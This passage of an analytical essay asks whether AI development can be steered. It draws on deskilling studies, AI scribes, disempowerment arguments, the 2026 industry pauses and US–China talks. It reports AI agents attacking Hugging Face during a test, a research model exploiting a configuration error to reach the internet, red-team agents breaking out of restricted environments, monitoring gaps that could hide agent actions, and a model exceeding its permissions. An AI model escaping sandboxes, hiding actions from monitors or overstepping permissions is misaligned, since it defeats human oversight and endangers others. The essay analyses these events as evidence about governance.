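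Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, 795 in the three months before their clinics introduced it and 648 in the three months after. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

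The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but that should have raised the detection rate. Zhou is more concerned about unmeasured differences, and notes that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent looking. Doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas as before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling, and adds that the season or the mix of patients could explain the result.

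Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of a different AI system. They recorded how often doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
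| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

They found no significant difference between the first and last periods for either group. But three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval does not rule out a fall of about five percentage points, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, also finds the evidence reassuring.

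The Polish doctors switched between colonoscopies with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors stopped using it altogether. A doctor who is used to seeing growths marked on the screen might search less carefully when the AI is off. Zhou mentions an experiment in which viewers' eyes moved less over colonoscopy videos when an AI system was on. This result makes the explanation plausible but doesn't establish it.

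Patients may still benefit overall. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. If those doctors also got worse at working alone, their hospital would find more adenomas but lose bargaining power, even if no patient was worse off. It would be less able to change suppliers, refuse a price rise or notice that the system had begun to miss growths.

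### AI scribes

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the doctor's notes, show how an institution can come to rely on AI for everyday work. *Totalitarian Technics* describes a report by Tierney and colleagues (2025) on a year in which doctors used scribes more than 2.5 million times. The doctors saved about 15,700 hours compared with colleagues who did not use scribes, or roughly 23 seconds per use. Most doctors (84%) and patients (56%) described their experience as positive, and almost 40% of patients said the doctor had spent more time than usual talking to them.

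In *Totalitarian Technics*, the philosopher Hugh Brosnahan accepts these benefits but doubts they will last. He uses Mumford's distinction between democratic technics, which people can adapt to their own lives, and totalitarian technics, which make people fit a central system. A scribe could be democratic if doctors spent the time it saved on their patients. But a hospital that judges itself by the number of appointments may fill that time with more appointments. Scribes would then illustrate Ellul's claim that people use technique to treat problems caused by earlier technique, since much of the paperwork exists for billing and record-keeping systems.

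Brosnahan also argues that a written record cannot capture a patient's tone, gestures or silences, and that doctors may come to neglect whatever the record leaves out. This is plausible, but doctors wrote notes long before AI, and a doctor who no longer has to type may notice more. He claims more broadly that technology by its nature tends towards control, because it embodies the kind of attention he associates with the brain's left hemisphere. This would be hard to test, like Ellul's claim about the essence of technique. His prediction about time is easier to check, since researchers could compare the number and length of appointments before and after a hospital adopts scribes.

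### Conversations with AI assistants

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied reliance on AI in private life in *Who's in Charge?*. They used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for cases that might lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

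Some users asked for every word of their messages to a romantic partner and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later regretted it, and one wrote, "it wasn't me." Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations the tool had flagged as moderate or severe. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse without intending to. Among rated conversations, flagged cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who gave ratings may have changed.

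The study has limits. Several of its authors work for Anthropic, and they mostly measured the potential for harm because they could not follow users afterwards. Sharma and colleagues also point out that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. For example, a sailor who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars still gets where she wants to go.

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this study and *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study suggests how private reliance on AI could affect institutions. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflected their members' values less well. The study did not test this, so it is evidence about how individuals use AI, not about whether companies or governments have become less responsive.

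### Votes, ownership and opposition

People might become less useful and still keep their votes. Pensioners in rich democracies mostly do no paid work and cannot be conscripted, yet politicians are often afraid to cut their pensions. This is good evidence that influence does not disappear as soon as people stop working. It is weaker evidence about a society where hardly anyone works, because pensioners can count on the support of younger workers who expect to retire.

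People could also live on income from AI companies they own. But the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares held by households, so existing ownership would protect the influence of only a few people. A government could tax the companies and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on the state for income while the state came to depend less on them.

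Earlier automation did not reduce people's influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues fear AI could. While British industry mechanised between 1832 and 1928, Parliament extended the vote from a small minority of men to all adults. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines moved people into other work, whereas AI may be able to do the new jobs too. Britain's history is consistent with this, since miners and railway workers gained influence partly because they could halt the country by striking. But if many jobs remain that AI cannot do well, the comparison with earlier automation is much more reassuring.

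AI may also help people defend their interests. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer can ask an assistant to explain her lease and draft a complaint. Her landlord can use one too, but he could probably already afford a lawyer, so she gains more. This helps her only if a court or council still has to take her complaint seriously, which depends on the institutions that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

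Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more generally that the scenario is still technologically deterministic, because all its feedback makes the problem worse and people slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that in practice people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and provoke others to organise against them. Widespread belief in a warning could lead people to prevent what it predicts, just as belief in a rumour that a bank is failing can cause it to fail. He expects fear of advanced AI to cause major social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

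Jedlička is right that the scenario needs to account for opposition, but his objection does not show that opposition would succeed. If strikes and refusals to serve are among people's strongest weapons, people have to use them while employers and governments still need their work and service. Gradual change makes this harder, because each step on its own may not seem worth a strike.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates people's real influence over civilisation from 0 to 1, and counts them as permanently disempowered only if they have lost that influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Parliaments could still meet after this happened. Depending on AI does not by itself meet this definition, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or take the decisions back. The scale does not specify whose influence counts or how to measure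 it, and the paper's examples of how disempowerment might happen are illustrations, not forecasts. But an institution can check whether it can still take a task back. A hospital, for example, could regularly schedule colonoscopies without AI and compare its doctors' results with those from before it bought the system.

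## Whether the pace and direction of AI development can be steered

Two AI companies paused parts of their own work in 2026 and later resumed them. These pauses are a good test of the autonomy claim because both pressures that Hughes and Dafoe describe were strong. The industry had committed hundreds of billions of dollars, and each company had rivals who might use a delay to overtake it.

Pace and direction can change separately. A company that pauses training for a month and then builds what it had planned has changed only the pace. A law that forbids one use of AI may change the direction of development without slowing it.

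### A future already written

Before any of these pauses, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued in *The future of AI is already written* that such efforts could only delay the inevitable. They run Mechanize, a start-up whose goal is to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where the water reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

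People who argue that technology is beyond human control cite simultaneous invention as evidence, but it proves less than they think. Their better argument is about substitutes. They accept that countries held back nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal and gas do the same job. They think the real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons. They add that Catholic monarchies failed to contain the printing press, that smugglers defeated Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and that American limits on encryption software collapsed within five years. Countries have refrained from cloning people, but a clone would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so we can learn little from one generation of restraint.

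The point about substitutes fits the history of restraint well. The other examples are less convincing, because in each one a government tried to stop people copying something cheap, such as a set of drawings or a program. The most advanced AI models need enormous data centres and chips that very few firms can make, so governments could restrict them more easily, at least until training becomes cheaper. Barnett and colleagues also concede that restrictions can cause delay. A forty-year delay would decide whether most people now at work keep their jobs, so it should count as control even if it looks insignificant centuries later.

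Barnett and colleagues also conclude that full automation will win out in almost every job, although some people hope that companies will build AI to assist workers instead of replacing them. In their example, someone with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Their conclusion is plausible where buyers care only about the result and the price. But a country that required human judges would lose little to its neighbours, so there is no reason to expect competition to force it to replace them.

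Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, objects that Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim from all technologies to those that offer a quick, overwhelming advantage. If people hold back a technology, Barnett and colleagues can always reply that its advantage was too small. Ellul's and Dafoe's theories also risk this circularity, but Barnett and colleagues avoid it for AI by saying in advance that its advantage will be overwhelming. They will have been wrong if rich countries forgo full automation for several decades after it becomes possible.

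Drago also points out that Mechanize needs staff. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", and he argues that nobody needs to work for an outcome that is certain. But Barnett and colleagues are consistent, because they accept one kind of control, over pace. They want faster development because they expect it to bring cures for disease and great wealth. Drago has an interest too, as the co-founder of another AI company.

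### Changing the order of inventions

Drago thinks people can influence the direction of AI development by building some technologies before others. For instance, governments subsidised wind and solar power before either could compete with coal, and both later became cheap. He expects workers threatened by automation to pay for AI that helps them compete with it. But he warns that companies must build these tools while ordinary people still have money to spend.

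Researchers call this approach differential technological development. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe illustrates it with the seatbelt, which someone could have invented before the car and had ready when cars became common. He considers the idea important and says AI safety research depends on it, but doubts that it is easy to apply. Someone has to find two paths that would both work and then foresee where each leads. Finding even one is hard enough that anyone who knows the next workable step in a technology can build a profitable business on it.

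Dafoe believes that competition limits choice without removing it. He responds to the complaint that talk of AI's inevitable arrival deprives citizens of agency. He says that a naive picture of what is possible does not help reformers, and that they should put their effort where its effects will last. *Human agency at stake* takes a similar middle position, accepting that automation is inevitable but denying that this is what curtails human agency.

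His doubts apply less to a pause than to a change of direction. A company can stop training a model without having found a better one to build, and it only needs to foresee that continuing might be dangerous.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI is about to escape control. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes a world in which control stays mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of people's work is controlling AI. In slides of the same title, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

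A new AI ability does not change the economy by itself. *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, lists some of the "speed limits" that slow the change: companies have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. An insurer might buy a claims-assessment model in an afternoon, then spend three years changing its records, contracts and staff. During those years its managers, customers and regulators can find and correct mistakes.

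Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to improve resilience, meaning defences spread across society, rather than rely on keeping powerful AI out of most people's hands. They call that second approach, nonproliferation, brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. It no longer helps once an attacker gets hold of a restricted model, whereas a hospital that has repaired its software is safer whoever attacks it.

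Slow adoption gives people a good deal of control over how they use AI, but less over its development, because a company can train its next model without waiting for insurers to reorganise. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had them, so the limits on how fast customers adopt AI didn't apply. AI companies can also adopt their own products much faster than an insurer can, as Anthropic did when it let Claude write most of its code.

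*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to infer that AI is like earlier technologies from the claim that its effects arrive gradually, since the effects might be gradual only at first. It argues that because AI is exceptional, the United States and its allies must keep control of its direction and not let their defences fall behind, but it does not conclude that companies should slow down. People who agree that AI is unusually dangerous can therefore still disagree about whether to race to develop it.

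### Who gains from talk of inevitability

Predictions of unstoppable progress long predate AI. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that Henry Adams extrapolated a general law of acceleration from the rate at which coal extraction doubled, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge added a social cause, arguing that superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to build them first. Fisher and Severini distinguish writers who think AI is certain to transform society from those who think it only likely, and argue that the first group bears a heavy burden of proof.

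Some critics think describing AI as inevitable serves the companies that build it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studies US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which industry witnesses often described AI as unavoidable. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said the genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." According to the study, a belief in inevitability makes legislators' work easier, presumably because they need not consider whether to stop something they think nobody can stop.

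*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds a similar message in essays by the heads of AI companies, including one from 2024 by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The paper says these essays present artificial general intelligence as the next stage of a long history, when it is the result of recent investment decisions. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) says that people who fear AI and people who promote it both treat its course as fixed, and so consider fewer policies.

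If Dafoe is right about competition, an executive might profit from saying that nobody can stop and still be correct. The stronger criticism is that believing this can help make it true. Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect AI to transform society feel pressure to get there first. In the version of the game between North and South where trust is enough to keep both from building the weapon, a country does better by refraining only while it thinks the chance of its rival building it is below one in three. Someone who persuaded both governments that the chance was one in two would start a race that neither wanted.

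### The money already committed

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after the first quarter. This was 77% more than in 2025, with much of it for data centres. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans further. This spending creates a pressure that Hughes would recognise, because companies with high fixed costs want to keep their equipment busy.

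The cost of a pause depends on which work stops. Suppose a company has $30 billion worth of chips that will be useful for five years. The chips lose about $16 million in value each day, so leaving them idle for two weeks would waste about $230 million. If the company stopped only training new models, it could still use the chips to run existing models for paying customers. The spending therefore gives it a stronger reason to keep its data centres running than to keep training. The reason to keep training still matters, because investors supplied much of the money in the hope of better models.

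Dafoe advises asking, at the start of a large investment, whether it will make a different path harder to choose later. The early stage of investment in AI data centres is passing quickly, but companies can still cancel buildings they have not started, and spending plans are easier to change than a finished power station.

### Rivals and the White House

Competition shaped Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is very close to the fourth step of the autonomy argument, that institutions cannot provide control because competition constrains them too. Anthropic's managers anticipated what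 would happen if they stopped alone and acted before any rival had defeated the company, which is the kind of selection in advance that Dafoe describes.

Anthropic can still pause under the new wording, and within six months it had stopped some of its work. But the change shows that a promise to stop is weak if the company can withdraw it when rivals come close.

The US government has mostly opposed restraining AI development. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said the United States would not allow "anything to control or stifle SI" (superintelligence, his preferred term for AI), according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also called AI almost completely good, with some bad elements that people had to manage carefully.

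The president's position makes restraint harder for everyone else, but it isn't evidence that the technology is autonomous, because it is his opinion about what is good for the country and another president might hold a different one. His government also deliberately slows AI development by Chinese developers. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the summit that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The government can therefore influence the pace of AI development, and it does so to stay ahead.

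### What the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work after the summer's security incidents, and OpenAI also held back a finished model. Each company decided for itself.

| Decision | What stopped | For how long | Whether rivals followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Part of the training of models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Anthropic paused some work that month, but xAI released a new model |
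| Anthropic, August 2026 | Cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators, and some higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training | OpenAI had already paused some of its training |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days | No; Anthropic released a model and Google announced one |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended | No; Google announced its new model two days after the news |

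OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the highest level of cybersecurity danger that OpenAI's rules recognise. The company stopped reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for models it meant to release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments and test them against attacks, while smaller training runs continued.

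OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, two days after confirming that the model had reached that level. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. The pause changed the conditions under which OpenAI trained and released the model, but did not prevent its release. During the pause, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also spoke of the urgency of preparing "for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

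The September pause was broader. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped using them with tools inside the company. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In July the company had taken nine days to identify its own agents as the likely attackers. This time it paused at about the date of the incident, so its feedback had improved.

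For part of the 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found ways to move between systems and reach the internet, and the company fixed the flaws before restarting training. It also cut off the models' internet access during training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in a trial review earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this.

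OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of a company giving something up, because it had planned to sell the model within weeks. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that, in internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it had permission to do. But a model that exceeds its instructions may also be a bad product, and withholding it protects the company's reputation as well as the public. The decision is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if customers had wanted the model as it was.

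These cases refute the claim that an AI company cannot stop even briefly. Blumenthal's prediction still holds if he meant the whole industry, because nobody has arranged an industry-wide pause. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about 7% of a year, and neither covered all of the company's work. A leading company can make pauses this short and limited without losing its position.

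### Attempts to slow down together

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, and *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay Dario Amodei published on 12 September, addressed the pace of the whole industry. Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

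So rivals copied the step that slows them down least. Coordinating the pace is harder, partly because competitors who agree to limit output may break antitrust law unless a government permits it. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 5.5. The release is consistent with Amodei's proposal, which was for companies to slow down together, but it shows how little one company's wish to slow down affects what it does while others continue.

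Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It did not stop any training and has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. An auditor could still make it easier for companies to show restraint later, because companies that can see what their rivals are doing have less reason to distrust them.

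Legislators can bind companies in ways that an accord cannot. New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most powerful models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In July 2026 the European Union delayed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, which shows that a legislature can lose its resolve before a law has had any effect. But it also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The ban changes the direction of AI development, since it forbids something people would otherwise make and sell, but none of these laws limits how fast a company may train its next model.

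### What came of the US–China dialogue

The United States and China are the closest real equivalent to North and South. At a meeting in Washington in September 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks about advanced AI and to set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the talks were due by November.

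Bessent described the plan on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they would keep competing.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. But Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that day that officials had yet to settle the details of the incident channel. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) found the two governments still divided over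 AI chips and export controls. They expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

By late November, the dialogue had produced an understanding about weapons and a promise to share information, but no limit on what either country develops. The understanding is also hard to verify, because nobody outside an army can easily tell whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or merely approved it, whereas a satellite can photograph a missile silo. The ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union signed and broke, is similarly hard to verify. The incident channel may prove more useful, because each government could compare the other's warnings with attacks on its own networks and gradually learn how far to trust them.

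### AI that builds AI

In Ellul's account, self-augmentation happens because people improve techniques a little at a time. AI companies now use their models to help develop the next ones, so the technology contributes to its own improvement more directly than in Ellul's examples.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does and how independently. On this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, where "led" means that Claude carried the work forward while people supervised it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so any tendency of the models to overrate their own part would inflate the figures.

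Anthropic also found no sustained twofold acceleration in development. The two findings are compatible because the work Claude doesn't speed up limits overall progress. If Claude did its 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, the remaining work would still take 74% of the original time, and the company would progress about 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to do half the work instantly to double the company's speed. If it did 90%, progress would be ten times as fast. A company might therefore see modest gains for years and then very large ones, unless it had to wait for chips or for experiments to finish.

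The acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement speeds up research by more than it makes the next improvement harder to find. As an invented example, suppose one doubling of AI's ability takes 12 months, and every later doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If each doubling makes research 1.8 times as fast, the next takes 10 months, the one after that about 8, and the sixth less than 5. If each makes research only 1.3 times as fast, the next takes nearly 14 months and the one after that 16. In the second case, progress slows unless companies keep adding staff and computers. Jones's work on inventors is a reason to expect improvements to become harder to find, but it does not show how much harder they will become in AI.

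Rapid feedback alone would not prove that AI development is autonomous. Anthropic's staff still supervise the work that Claude leads, and a company could refuse to start the next training run. But faster development leaves less time for correction. The EU's duties for high-risk systems will begin more than a year after the EU postponed them. If AI's abilities doubled every five months, they would double at least three times in that period.

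Reliance on AI for research also makes a pause more disruptive. When Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research, the company could have switched it off for two weeks with little disruption. At 26%, it would have to find people to take over a quarter of the work or leave that work undone. OpenAI's September pause covered its own internal use of its best models, so the company probably experienced some of this disruption. Managers who rely on AI for most of their research might find the same pause almost unthinkable, even if they could still order it.

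### What would count as evidence

A fair test of whether AI development can be steered requires deciding beforehand which events would support each side. Otherwise either side can explain away the evidence against it, whether by dismissing every pause as too short or by describing every race as something people chose.

| Situation | Would favour autonomy | Would favour choice |
|---|---|---|
| A company stops for safety and a rival overtakes it | It restarts with the problem unsolved | It stays stopped, or the rival stops too |
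| A regulator objects to a very profitable model | The government gives way | The model stays off the market |
| The US and China agree on a limit that costs both of them something | One breaks it and the other follows | Both keep it for years |
| AI leads most of a company's research | Managers want to switch it off but cannot afford to | They switch it off when they see a danger |

A slowdown in AI development would not support either side of the argument if it happened because companies ran out of money or electricity, since nobody would have chosen it. How much people give up by refusing a technology also matters, as it did with the supersonic airliner. Refusing a model that few people want is weak evidence that people can choose.

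A company's reasons for acting are the hardest thing to observe. OpenAI restarted its training on 1 October after repairing the flaws its agents had found, which suggests that it chose when to proceed. But it also restarted the day after Google announced a new model and nine days after Anthropic released one. Outside evaluators working inside the company, as Amodei proposed, could have seen whether its managers were waiting for the repairs or responding to competitors.
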